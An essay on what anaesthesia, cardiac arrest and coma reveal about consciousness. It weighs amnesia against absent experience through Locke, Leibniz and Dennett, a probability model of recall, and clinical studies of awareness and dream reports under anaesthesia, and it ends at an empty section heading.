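# What Unconscious States Show About Consciousness: Evidence from Anaesthesia, Cardiac Arrest and Recovery

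## What it means to be unconscious, and why a patient may recall nothing

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a person can undergo surgery without feeling it, moving, or remembering it. *General Anesthesia, Sleep, and Coma* (Brown, Lydic and Schiff, 2010) reported that nearly 60,000 people a day had a general anaesthetic for surgery in the United States alone. Typically, the anaesthetist injects a drug and asks the patient to count, and the patient stops after a few numbers. Hours later, the patient wakes and says there was nothing in between. Most people who survive a cardiac arrest say much the same about the time when their heart had stopped.

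A patient who reports "nothing in between" is making two claims, that they now have no memory of those hours and that they had no experience during them. A patient in *Acceptability of intravenous propofol sedation for adolescent dental care* made both claims the day after treatment: "do not remember anything and do not feel anything". (Propofol is a common intravenous anaesthetic; the dentists used it for sedation, which is lighter than general anaesthesia.) In that study, 43 patients (91.5%) had no memory of the procedure. The researchers had also shown every patient a picture of a red car for ten seconds before treatment, and only seven could later name its colour. Some of that may be ordinary forgetting, but the patients had looked at the picture. Philosophers dispute how far anyone can infer from a patient's lack of memory that the patient had no experience.

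### Four ways to end up with a blank

The simplest explanation for a patient recalling nothing is that no experience occurred, and it is a plausible one. Brown and his co-authors describe anaesthetic drugs acting at many sites in the cortex, thalamus and brain stem. They compare anaesthesia at surgical depth with brain-stem death, because the patient has weak reflexes, no response to painful stimuli and no drive to breathe. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain will expect this explanation to be right much of the time.

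An experience may also have occurred without the brain ever storing it. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* divides memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and describes how midazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, impairs a person's ability to retain what happens after the dose. During surgery to straighten a curved spine, the anaesthetist sometimes lightens the anaesthetic so that the patient can move their legs on command, which shows that the spinal cord still works. Ideally, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Remimazolam combined with propofol for intraoperative wake-up testing in scoliosis correction surgery*, the patient understands and obeys the instructions but later has no memory of doing so. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported seven such operations in *Feasibility of a Modified Wake‐Up Test Without Intraoperative Neurophysiological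 Monitoring*. All the patients lifted their legs when asked, and only one reported any recall, which was limited. Seven patients are too few to establish a rate, and the paper is careless in places (it calls them all minors but lists two as 25 and 26 years old). Still, these cases show that a person can follow spoken instructions during an operation and report no memory of it afterwards.

Patients waking from anaesthesia can also be responsive but later not remember it. *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam*, an exploratory trial, tested memory at the point where patients could again say their own name. Patients given propofol kept memories from that time, but those given remimazolam, a short-acting benzodiazepine, did not.

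Work on mice suggests how a drug can affect memory and arousal separately. The anaesthetic etomidate strengthens inhibition through a receptor that contains a part called the α5 subunit, and it weakens the changes between neurons in the hippocampus on which new memories depend. Mice bred without that subunit escaped the memory impairment, yet etomidate sedated them as heavily as it did normal mice. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review that covers this work, concludes that missing recall cannot identify what failed earlier: conscious processing, the forming of a memory, or contact with the surroundings. (The mouse result is about sedation as an observer measures it, so it leaves open what the animals experienced.)

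A third possibility is that the brain stored the experience but then lost it or could not retrieve it. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* found that propofol anaesthesia weakened memory for material that people had learned before the injection, perhaps as much as 30 to 60 minutes before. The remimazolam trial found no such loss with either of its drugs, so the effect is unsettled. Retrieval can also fail. According to *Awareness Among the Patients Under General Anesthesia*, some patients recall nothing right after surgery but remember events from it one or two weeks later. If the late memory is genuine and not pieced together afterwards, it was already stored when the patient first reported recalling nothing.

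Finally, a patient may remember but not say so, and whether they do depends largely on what the hospital asks. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* describes a comparison by Mashour of two ways of questioning patients after surgery. One was a routine quality check, which asked whether they were satisfied with the anaesthetic and, if not, why. The other was a structured interview about the anaesthetic itself, repeated over two or three visits, which found five times as many cases of awareness. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (Guo, Cheng and Yi, 2026) reports a larger gap. The usual estimate for remembered awareness in routine surgery is 0.1% to 0.2% of patients, but a British and Irish audit that relied on patients' own reports found about 1 in 19,600, some twenty to forty times lower. The populations differed as well as the questions, so underreporting doesn't explain the whole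 gap.

### Consciousness, responsiveness and memory

In everyday and medical speech, "unconscious" can mean that a person does not respond, does not notice the surroundings, or has no experience at all. These do not always occur together, so the evidence is hard to interpret without a separate term for each.

*Consciousness* here means experience: there is something it is like to be in the state, whether or not the person responds, remembers or reports. *Responsiveness* is an observable reaction to a command or stimulus. Clinicians routinely treat responsiveness as a sign of consciousness. Brown and colleagues say that an anaesthetist can easily assess loss of consciousness by asking the patient to follow a moving finger with the eyes, but strictly, that test detects the loss of a response. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, criticise laboratory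 studies for the same reason, since researchers have often compared a waking brain with one "presumed unconscious" because the person did not respond. With ketamine, that presumption can be badly wrong. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cite a study in which every participant coming round from the drug reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room.

Those dreams are a case of *disconnected consciousness*, experience that arises from within while the person has no experience of the surroundings. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) classifies dreams under anaesthesia the same way. *Connected consciousness* is experience of the surroundings or of one's own body, which during surgery could include the surgeon's voice or the incision. The distinction between connected and disconnected consciousness matters most for the patient's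 welfare. Scheinin and colleagues regard disconnection as the mark of a successful anaesthetic and add that complete unconsciousness is difficult to confirm in an experiment. For a theory of consciousness, the important distinction is between being conscious and being unconscious, and a patient who dreamed through an operation was conscious.

*Explicit recall* means being able to remember an event and say so later. *Implicit memory* is an effect of past information on later performance without such recall. Suppose a recording plays the word "pension" during surgery. The next day, the patient doesn't remember it but, when asked for a word beginning with "pen", says "pension" more readily than people who were not played the recording. *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert and colleagues, 2021) lists this kind of word completion among the standard tests. A positive result shows that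 the brain took in the word, but not that the patient experienced hearing it.

The table compares these terms. Its three rows on anaesthesia follow Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019) in *General Anesthesia*, except that the entry on responding allows for muscle paralysis, as Scheinin and colleagues do. The remaining rows apply the same terms to other states.

| State | Experience | Experience of surroundings or body | Response to command | Explicit recall later | Implicit memory later |
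|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usual | Usual |
| Dreaming in sleep | Yes | Seldom | No | Sometimes | Possible |
| General anaesthesia, unconscious | No | No | No | No | Possible |
| General anaesthesia, disconnected | Yes | No | No | Possible | Possible |
| General anaesthesia, connected | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless paralysed | Possible, probably rare | Possible |
| Coma | Presumably none | Presumably none | No | Not expected | Uncertain |

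The three anaesthesia rows show why a patient's lack of recall is hard to interpret. A patient who dreams and forgets the dream does not respond during the operation and recalls nothing afterwards. The same is true of a paralysed patient who feels the surgery but forms no memory of it. We cannot distinguish either patient from one who had no experience at all by response and recall alone.

### What an anaesthetic is meant to do

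A review led by the anaesthetist Emery Brown defines general anaesthesia as a combination of unconsciousness, amnesia, pain relief and immobility, with breathing, circulation and temperature kept under control. In Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* (2026), Brown says he tells patients that they will be unconscious, perceive no pain and form no memories, and that he will probably relax their muscles. The definition lists amnesia separately from unconsciousness, although patients would have nothing to forget if their unconsciousness were complete and certain.

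Separate drugs can serve these aims. Shanker, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *Perioperative Multimodal General Anesthesia Focusing on Specific CNS Targets*, tested one such combination on twenty heart-surgery patients aged 60 or over. Propofol was the main drug for producing unconsciousness. Remifentanil (an opioid), ketamine, dexmedetomidine, magnesium and a local anaesthetic in the chest wall blocked the nerve signals that injury sets off, and rocuronium kept the muscles still. These roles overlap, because several of the drugs against pain signals also lower arousal. The team gave no separate drug for amnesia, reasoning that suppressing consciousness would also produce amnesia.

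Some anaesthetists have long added a benzodiazepine so that a patient who briefly regains consciousness will not remember it. Guo and colleagues object that someone may suffer during the operation and have no memory of it to report, and that evidence that a drug impairs memory does not show that it prevents the experience of surgery. They still accept a role for these drugs when the anaesthetist cannot be sure the anaesthesia is deep enough. But their objection applies to any drug that blocks memory, because a patient's failure to report awareness is then weaker evidence that there was none.

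Paralysis also prevents patients from showing awareness by moving. Rocuronium acts mainly where nerves meet muscles, by blocking the receptors through which nerves make muscles contract. It does not cause unconsciousness. A patient who is awake under a full dose cannot speak, open the eyes or lift a finger, and the ventilator keeps the breathing regular whatever the patient feels. The anaesthetist has to rely on heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, tears and brain activity, and even heart rate is unavailable while a heart-lung machine is running. A cuff can keep the drug out of one forearm so that the patient can answer by moving that hand.

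### Brain recordings, cardiac arrest and coma

The electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltages that large groups of neurons near the brain's surface produce together. Under most anaesthetics, the waves grow slower and larger as the dose rises, then break up into bursts separated by flat stretches, and at the deepest level the trace goes flat. Ketamine, however, leaves much fast activity in place. According to Chauhan and Khan, no bedside monitor can yet reliably distinguish disconnected experience from unconsciousness.

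In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping, so blood stops flowing to the brain. The person loses responsiveness within seconds, and the EEG usually flattens soon after. Chest compressions restore only part of the normal flow, so the brain's condition may vary from minute to minute during resuscitation.

Coma usually follows severe brain injury. A comatose patient lies with closed eyes, and no stimulus will wake them. In the vegetative state, the eyes open and close in cycles and the patient may grimace or move, but without any sign of purpose. A patient who begins to track objects with the eyes or follow some commands, even inconsistently, has reached the minimally conscious state. Neurologists assign all three categories by observing the patient's behaviour.

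When a patient recalls nothing of a period of minutes or hours, experience may have stopped, or it may have continued and left nothing the patient can report. Researchers must decide what kind of evidence should settle which happened. The patient's own report comes from the only person who could have had the experience, but it comes late and relies on a memory that the drugs or the injury may have damaged. Third-party evidence, meaning behaviour and brain activity that other people can observe or record, is available at the time. But to use it, researchers need some way of knowing which behaviour and brain activity go with experience.

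## Whether recalling nothing shows that nothing was experienced

Philosophers debated this question about dreamless sleep long before there were anaesthetics. René Descartes held that thinking, in which he included sensing and feeling, is the essence of the mind. On his view, a mind that stopped thinking would stop existing, so it must think all night, even when the sleeper remembers nothing afterwards. John Locke thought this absurd, and said so in *Of Ideas*, the second book of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). The obvious defence of Descartes was that sleepers think and then forget, and almost the same dispute about forgetting arises over anaesthesia.

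### Locke and Leibniz on dreamless sleep

Locke held that whether he had been thinking last night was a question of fact, and that nobody could settle it by defining the soul as a thing that always thinks. The same method could equally prove that a watch thinks for as long as it runs. He believed that thinking is something the soul does and can stop doing, just as a body can stop moving.

Locke's arguments against the view that we think during sleep and forget it vary in quality. He asked who could believe, without evidence, that most people think for hours every night yet could remember none of it if someone woke them in the middle. He knew a scholar with a good memory who had never dreamed until a fever in his mid-twenties. He also argued that such thinking would be useless, because the soul would be like a mirror that receives images and keeps none, and that nature would not waste so fine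 a faculty for a quarter of its existence. But the uselessness of a thought is poor evidence that it didn't occur. A patient who feels an incision under a drug that blocks memory gains nothing from the experience either, but it is still possible.

Locke is more convincing when he says that nobody can think without being conscious of it. He compared saying that a man always thinks but is not always aware of it to saying that a man is always hungry but does not always feel it. If "thinking" means experience, he is right, because there must be something it is like to have an experience. This point concerns awareness at the time, however, and Locke moves from it to a claim about memory. He finds it improbable that a soul should think for a long while and not know, the next moment, that it had done so. But a person can be fully aware of a pain while it lasts and have forgotten it a minute later.

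Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he finished around 1704. In Book II, he agrees that the question is one of fact but denies that only the sleeper's own awareness can settle it. We believe in particles too small to see because they explain things we can see, and he thought we should accept perceptions too faint to notice for the same reason. People who live beside a watermill stop noticing it, though the sound still reaches their ears. Some sleepers wake more easily than others, which he took as a sign that they had been sensing more of the room. If someone points out a noise we have just ignored, we can often recall having heard it.

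Even so, Leibniz's claim was weaker than the claim that people have experiences and then forget them. He thought that in dreamless sleep, or after a stunning blow, the soul has countless small, confused sensations but neither pleasure nor pain, because pleasure and pain are perceptions that one notices. A surgical patient in that condition would not be suffering. Much of what he called perception would now be called unconscious processing, and evidence that it continues under anaesthesia would not show that the patient experienced anything.

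He also attacked the premise that we are aware of all our thoughts. If awareness of a thought takes a second thought, and awareness of that one takes a third, nobody could ever move on to a new subject. Gennaro (2018), in *Anesthesia and Consciousness*, defends a modern version of Locke's premise that answers this objection, the higher-order thought theory. It holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. The series stops because this further thought is usually unconscious. The theory requires awareness during the experience but not memory of it afterwards, so it allows that a patient could have felt a pain and forgotten it.

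Locke also objected that a soul with its own joys and pains during sleep would be a different person from the waking man, who knows no more of them than of a stranger's feelings in the Indies. Isaac Watts replied that Socrates has the same soul and the same body whether asleep or awake. Leibniz added that a man who lost all his memories and had to learn everything afresh would still be the same man. Their replies seem stronger than Locke's objection, but the anaesthetic case doesn't depend on who is right, because even if a forgotten pain belonged to some other person, that person would still have felt it.

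### Dennett's paralysed patient

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the anaesthetic case in *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of remarks from 1929 to 1948. He noted that most people think an anaesthetised patient feels nothing, but others suggest that the patient may feel things and then forget them completely. He did not pursue the question further. In the preceding remark, he compared each person's certainty of being conscious to a mighty force that moves nothing and so does no work. The two remarks can be read together to mean that a patient's certainty of being conscious now does not help us decide whether they were conscious an hour ago.

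Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, made the possibility concrete, starting from a real episode. In the 1940s some doctors operated using curare, a paralysing drug that they mistook for a general anaesthetic. The patients lay still but afterwards complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Eventually a doctor volunteered to take curare under test conditions and confirmed what the patients had said.

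Dennett then imagined adding a second drug to the curare, one that leaves experience and memory alone for some hours and then wipes out all memory of those hours. The patients would feel the whole operation, be unable to show it, and wake with nothing to report. Most people would refuse this mixture as a substitute for an anaesthetic even if it were cheaper and safer. Dennett asked how we know that the anaesthetics in use are not such a mixture. He had some reason to ask, because anaesthetists already gave curare routinely and had drugs that impair memory. A prominent anaesthetist told him that when they suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine "to get us off the hook".

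Dennett argued that patients under general anaesthesia feel no pain, based on how the drugs affect the brain. All general anaesthetics, he wrote, depress the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem that keeps the cortex aroused. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they fade there without the usual spread of further activity. If feeling pain normally requires the brain to finish analysing such signals, as he thought the evidence showed, then the patient does not feel it. He rejected the simpler argument that anaesthetics make people unconscious and that unconscious people feel no pain. He thought it begged the question, because without an account of consciousness nobody can tell unconsciousness from a strange form of paralysis.

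This is the right sort of answer because it would distinguish real anaesthesia from the curare mixture even if no patient ever remembered anything. But the physiology dates from 1978, and ketamine, which produces fast brain activity and vivid dreams, fits it badly. The argument is also only about pain, so a patient could dream through the operation without contradicting it. And the link between cortical analysis and felt pain depends in practice on reports from people who could say when they were in pain.

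### Erased, or never experienced at all

Dennett also mentions a theory on which anaesthetics disrupt memory so badly that the patient forgets each moment as it passes. On that theory, the patient could never finish perceiving anything and so would feel no pain. Forgetting that fast would amount to not having had the experience, which raises the question of whether having an experience that is then erased is always different from never having it.

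Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, argued that they are not. They described two ways a person could end up with a false memory. In an *Orwellian* revision, the person has an accurate experience and the brain rewrites the memory afterwards, like the Ministry of Truth in *1984*. In a *Stalinesque* revision, the brain alters the information before the person experiences anything. The person then has a false experience and remembers it accurately, as the audience at a show trial remembers a bogus confession. Over long periods the difference is clear. If a surgeon could implant a memory in you on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you still would not have seen her on Sunday.

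Over fractions of a second, the difference between forgetting an experience and never having had it is much less clear. When a shape flashes on a screen and another follows it very quickly, people report seeing only the later one. Yet if they have to guess whether there were one or two, they do better than chance. Perhaps they saw the earlier shape and immediately forgot it, or they never saw it and the brain used the information unconsciously. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "a difference that makes no difference", because both accounts predict the same reports and guesses, and place the same events at the same points in the brain. The person in the experiment can't tell which is true either. For one account to be right and the other wrong, there would have to be a finishing line in the brain that information crosses to become conscious, and they argue that there is none.

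At least one critic has replied that Dennett and Kinsbourne misdescribe the flashing-shapes experiments and that there are good theoretical grounds for preferring the Stalinesque account. But even if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the blur they describe lasts only up to several hundred milliseconds, and they say themselves that the ordinary distinction works without trouble on everyday time scales. An operation lasts minutes or hours. A patient who hears an instruction, works out which limb it refers to and moves that limb has remembered the instruction for longer than the blur lasts. If that patient felt pain for a minute and has forgotten it by evening, the pain happened. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument applies at most to fragments, such as a sound that a heavily sedated brain registers and loses within a fraction of a second. Perhaps nothing settles whether the patient heard such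 a sound.

### Inverse zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experience. In *Inverse zombies, anesthesia awareness, and the hard problem of unconsciousness*, Mashour and LaRock (2008) described the opposite case, an inverse zombie, which is conscious but appears insensate. It does not speak, move, obey commands or react to a painful stimulus. They argued that inverse zombies, unlike philosophical zombies, exist. A patient who is awake during surgery may have a tube in the throat that prevents speech, a drug in the muscles that prevents movement, and an opioid that dulls the body's reactions to injury. They estimated that there are about 45,000 such patients a year in the United States, based on 30 million general anaesthetics a year and the usual estimate of one or two cases per thousand.

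Mashour and LaRock took this as a factual refutation of behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to behave in certain ways. A behaviourist could fairly reply that careful versions of the view refer to what a person is disposed to do, and that a paralysed patient in pain would scream if the paralysing drug wore off.

One reader of *Inverse p-zombies*, a LessWrong post with long extracts from the paper, objected that a true inverse zombie would be indistinguishable from an unconscious thing in every respect, like a conscious rock. If any instrument could detect its consciousness, it would not be an inverse zombie. Another reader answered that the patients are inverse zombies only in their behaviour, since their brains are working differently from those of unconscious patients. That seems correct, and it makes the idea more useful. Gennaro likens the case to locked-in syndrome,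 in which brain damage takes away movement but leaves consciousness normal. In both cases, an observer who looks only at behaviour would miss the person's consciousness, but a better instrument might detect it.

The figure of 45,000 has a further problem. The estimate of one or two per thousand counts only people who remembered being awake and eventually told someone. It leaves out patients who were awake and paralysed but later unable to remember, who would be better examples of inverse zombies.

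### How much a blank is worth

We can use probability theory to make the inference from "I recall nothing" precise. Before anyone questions the patient, let *p* be the probability that the patient had an experience during the operation. Let *r* be the probability that a patient who had an experience recalls it when asked. Assume for now that nobody reports an experience they didn't have.

A patient can then draw a blank in two ways. Either there was an experience and the patient fails to recall it, which has probability p(1 − r), or there was none, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pr. So the probability that a patient who recalls nothing did have an experience is

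P(experience | no recall) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If *p* is 0.3, an illustrative figure, then 300 of 1,000 patients had some experience. If memory was working well and *r* is 0.9, 270 of the 300 recall it and 30 do not. Together with the 700 who experienced nothing, that makes 730 patients who recall nothing, and the share of them with a forgotten experience is about 0.04. If a drug has nearly abolished memory and *r* is 0.05, only 15 of the 300 recall their experience and 285 do not. The share is then 285 of 985, or about 0.29, which is almost the same as the 0.3 of all patients who had an experience.

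The table gives the probability of a forgotten experience, after a blank, for other starting points.

| Prior probability of experience (p) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

If *r* is the chance that a person would recall an experience they had, then recalling nothing multiplies the odds that they had one by 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, which is strong evidence against experience. When *r* is 0.05, they fall by only 5%, and when *r* is zero, recalling nothing is no evidence at all. Locke may therefore have been reasoning quite well about his sleepers, since someone with a healthy memory who is woken and questioned immediately might well have a high *r*. A patient questioned the day after a dose of midazolam probably does not, so the same argument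 fails there.

False reports do happen, contrary to one of the assumptions, but they have little effect on the probability that a patient who recalls nothing had an experience. Suppose that 1% of the patients who had no experience nevertheless report one. With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.05, the probability of experience after a blank stays at about 0.29. The probability that a patient who reports an experience actually had one changes much more, falling from 1 to about 0.68, because 1,000 patients would give 7 false reports and 15 true ones.

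The other assumption is that *r* is a single number, but a long, frightening experience may be easier to remember than a brief, dull one. *r* also describes only patients who had an experience. If patients tend to become conscious when the dose runs low, their memory may also be working better than the average patient's, in which case testing the average patient's memory would underestimate *r*.

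### Is forgotten experience an idle hypothesis?

A sceptic may accept the arithmetic and still object that anyone can suppose a forgotten experience behind any gap in memory. Locke made this objection to the claim that the soul thinks during sleep. It is fair against anyone who adds that no possible observation could reveal the experience, but Dennett doesn't say this about his curare mixture. He says in a footnote that his patients can't in fact communicate but could in principle, since electrodes on the nerves that drive the muscles could let them send a signal.

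Counting memories cannot test the hypothesis. The share of patients who recall an experience is the product *pr*, so the count gives that product but not *p* or *r* separately. If 0.15% of patients remember being awake during surgery, it may be that 0.15% were awake and all of them remember, or equally that 30% were awake and one in 200 of those remembers. Anyone who concludes from the low rate of recall that awareness is rare has assumed that *r* is close to 1.

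Researchers therefore need another measurement, and one option is to estimate *r* directly from people who show that they are conscious while the drug is acting. Of the seven patients who lifted their legs on request during spinal operations, only one had any later recall, which would put *r* at about one in seven. If *p* is 0.3, the probability that a patient who recalls nothing had an experience would then be about 0.27. Larger studies of the same kind could give a firmer figure. This approach assumes that a patient who obeys an instruction is having an experience, and someone determined to deny this could say that the brain handled the instruction unconsciously.

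Another test is to vary how soon people are asked what they experienced. Locke suggested a version of this when he proposed waking a man from a sound sleep and asking what he was thinking at that moment. If people have experiences and then forget them, they should report more of them the sooner they are asked. If they had none, the delay should make no difference, apart from any false memories that build up with time. Dennett and Kinsbourne make a related point about normal perception, that people questioned the next day may no longer be able to give an account. Finding no reports at any delay would not rule out experience, because a drug that stops memories from forming at all would produce the same result. In that case, the evidence has to come from the operation itself, either from the responses of a hand that the paralysing drug has not reached or from brain activity that researchers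 have good reason to associate with experience.

Until such evidence is in, people disagree about who has to prove what. Locke put the burden on those who claim that the soul always thinks. He conceded that it may think and forget, but held that it is just as possible, and much more probable, that it sometimes doesn't think. Leibniz replied that it takes even more confidence to maintain that nothing happens in the soul without our noticing. In the formula, they disagree about *p*. Where *r* is high, this disagreement soon stops mattering, because a report of no memories lowers the probability of experience for both sides. Where *r* is near zero, such a report leaves each side's probability almost unchanged, and only evidence about the brain or the patient's behaviour at the time can change it. No single value of *p* suits every patient, since it ought to be far lower for someone whose EEG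 is flat than for someone under light sedation.

An anaesthetist also has to act before the question is settled, and one mistake could do more harm than the other. Mashour and LaRock ask whether clinicians should ensure adequate pain relief, and be careful what they say in the operating theatre, even when the patient shows every sign of being unconscious. A small *p* may be enough to justify both precautions, because they take little effort and an hour of undetected pain would be a serious harm. This is a reason to take the precautions, but it does not change the value of *p*.

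## What people report afterwards: interviews after surgery and repeated awakenings

Locke wanted to wake a sleeping man and ask him about his experience. An anaesthetist can't do this with a patient on the operating table, so nearly everything patients say about their time under anaesthesia comes from interviews minutes, days or weeks afterwards. Researchers who sedate healthy volunteers can come much closer to Locke's test. Their volunteers report experiences far more often than surgical patients do, partly because they are asked sooner.

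### The interview after surgery

Most studies that look for awareness during surgery use some version of an interview that Brice and two colleagues published in 1970. Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues (2004), in *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia*, used a version with five questions, in substance these:

1. What is the last thing you remember from before you fell asleep?
2. What is the first thing you remember after that?
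3. Do you remember anything in between?
4. Did you have a dream during the operation?
5. What was the worst part of it?

Questions 1 and 2 establish where the gap begins and ends, which helps the interviewer avoid counting a memory of the recovery room as a memory of surgery. The wording does not suggest pain, voices or paralysis, so a patient who reports any of these does so unprompted. Versions vary a little, and the one in a recent trial protocol, *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams*, ends with a question about whether the dream was pleasant.

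Sebel and colleagues studied 19,575 adults at seven American academic hospitals. They tried to interview everyone twice, in the recovery room and at least a week later, and reached 85% the first time and 67% the second. They counted an account as awareness if staff confirmed the event, or if the investigators believed the memory was real without confirmation. They did not count vague memories of music or talk that probably came from just before or after the anaesthetic. That left 25 cases, or 0.13%, and another 46 possible ones. The maker of a brain monitor for use during anaesthesia paid for the study and stood to benefit from a high figure, but large studies in other countries have also found 1 or 2 cases per 1,000. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* averages several trials that used structured interviews and reports 0.25% for definite awareness, with a further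 0.32% possible.

Some of the 25 accounts contain details that staff could check. One woman remembered a conversation about her tattoos and about what the surgeons had found in her abdomen. A heart patient heard that a doctor had forgotten to connect a catheter to its bag and that there was urine all over the floor. About half of the patients had been unable to move or breathe, and seven had felt pain. Other accounts describe little more than the breathing tube going in, which happens before surgery starts. In the British and Irish audit of patients' own reports, Cook and Pandit found that about two-thirds of the cases happened while the anaesthetic was taking effect or wearing off.

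In the American study, reports of such memories became more common in the week after surgery. In the recovery room, 0.30% of patients said they remembered something from between falling asleep and waking, and at the later interview 0.61% did. Fourteen of the 25 cases of awareness were identified only at the second interview. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, who wrote the audit's chapter on patients' experiences, describe a Swedish study in which patients had three interviews. Six patients reported awareness in the recovery room, seven more one to three days after surgery, and another five after one to two weeks.

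Pandit and his co-authors suggest that the final waking makes more sense to patients, so memories of it at first interfere with memories from the operation, and that repeated questions help bring the earlier memories back. Some patients may instead piece the memory together during the week from what they have heard about operations. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. A detail like the unconnected catheter is evidence of real memory, unless somebody mentioned it to the patient afterwards. If the late memories are real, the American figure is slightly too low, because a third of the patients never had the second interview. At the same rate of late memories, those patients would have added about seven cases, bringing the total rate to 0.16%.

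This rate is the product *pr* from the formula for forgotten experience, applied here only to connected experience, so it does not measure the share of patients who were aware at the time. Pandit and colleagues call the interview a test of memory for that reason. They describe sedated volunteers who could hold a conversation, and might recognise a word heard a few minutes earlier, but could not recall it once fully conscious again. *Psychology in the operating theatre* (Wang, Deeprose and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about patients given midazolam for an endoscopy. Many later believe they were unconscious, although they were awake and able to communicate.

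Cook and Pandit suggest two opposite reasons why the audit found far fewer cases than Brice interviews do. Some experiences may be too trivial to report. One patient in another study answered yes in a Brice interview but did not think it worth discussing. Other experiences may be too distressing to talk about, and several people who contacted the audit had shown phobic avoidance for decades. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* also reported more cases with the Brice questions than with a general quality check, but there were very few cases overall. Among the men, the Brice questions found three in 508 and the quality check found none in 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

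### Why dream reports range from 3% to 80%

Patients report dreams far more often than awareness. Sikka and colleagues collected 157 studies from 1921 to 2024, with 87,866 participants. Typically 3% to 8% of patients in the large clinical trials recalled a dream, compared with often 40% to 80% of volunteers in experiments.

Part of the gap may come from what researchers count as a dream. Brice's definition covers any experience, other than awareness, that the patient remembers and believes happened between going under and waking up. Only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined dreaming, and nearly all of those followed Brice. Most surgical patients therefore have to decide for themselves whether a stray image or a pleasant feeling was a dream. Most of the experimental studies define dreaming as experience that arises from within while a person is unresponsive, and their interviews are usually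 longer.

The delay before the interview also accounts for some of the difference. Sebel and colleagues found that 6% of patients reported dreams in the recovery room but only 3.4% did at the later interview, the reverse of the trend for memories of the operation. Patients report more dreams when they are asked as soon as they wake. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that asked this early, excluding ketamine, in which 22% to 28% of patients remembered dreaming, still well below the experimental figures. Two studies in the Sikka review found more dream reports when patients were asked just after removal of the breathing tube than when they were asked later, in the recovery unit. Three others asked everyone within eight minutes and found that a few minutes more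 or less made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect, since people forget ordinary dreams soon after waking.

Expectation also affects what people report. In three studies, staff encouraged patients to imagine a favourite place before the anaesthetic took effect, and more of them reported dreams afterwards. In a fourth study, the suggestion made the dreams happier but no more frequent. Volunteers receive a similar suggestion when they consent to a study of dreaming. These studies do not show whether a suggestion causes dreams, helps people remember them, or only makes people readier to say that they had one. Reports may also depend on who asks and where. The seven hospitals in Sebel's study all used the same five questions, yet the rate of dreaming ranged from 1.1% to 10.7%, while the rate of awareness stayed between 0.09% and 0.21%.

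People who often remember their dreams at home are more likely to report one after an anaesthetic. Six of eight adult studies found this, a more consistent result than any for age, sex or anxiety. Perhaps these people retain dreams better than others do, in which case *r* differs from patient to patient, but they may also dream more.

The choice of drug makes a large difference to how often people report dreams, but its effect is hard to isolate. Every clinical study in which at least 65% of patients recalled a dream used ketamine or a closely related drug. Propofol led to more dream reports than the alternative in seven comparisons, fewer in one, and about the same in five. People also wake more quickly and clearly from some of these drugs than from others, which affects how well they can answer questions. In one study, a quarter of the volunteers given ketamine were aware of their surroundings,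 so some were only lightly sedated. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative that produces brain waves much like those of deep sleep, was associated with fewer dreams in hospitals and more in laboratories. These results are not directly comparable, because hospitals had mostly added it to propofol or another drug, while the laboratories gave it alone.

Dreams during anaesthesia do not seem to be a sign that the anaesthetic was too light. Many hospitals measure depth with the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 calculated from the EEG, where lower means deeper. Of eleven adult studies, four found more dreams at lower scores during the operation and seven found no relationship. Two studies that looked at the moment of waking found more dreams with higher scores, so being more alert on waking may help people to report their dreams. Sikka and colleagues also conclude that dreaming is unrelated to awareness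 of surgery, but their table of outcomes lists one large study that found a link.

Sikka and colleagues think the gap between hospital and laboratory probably comes from fragile memory rather than a difference in how often people dream. They cite their own recent trial, in which 93% of patients recalled a dream. The team talked to the patients about dreaming beforehand, used propofol, used EEG to guide the awakening, minimised disturbance and asked questions immediately. This is good evidence that surgical patients can report dreams as often as volunteers do. It doesn't show that other patients dream as often and forget, because a slow, quiet return to consciousness may give dreams more time to form, and talking about dreaming beforehand may encourage people to have them. The laboratory differs from the hospital in nearly all of these respects, so *p*, *r* or both could be higher there.

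### Waking volunteers and asking at once

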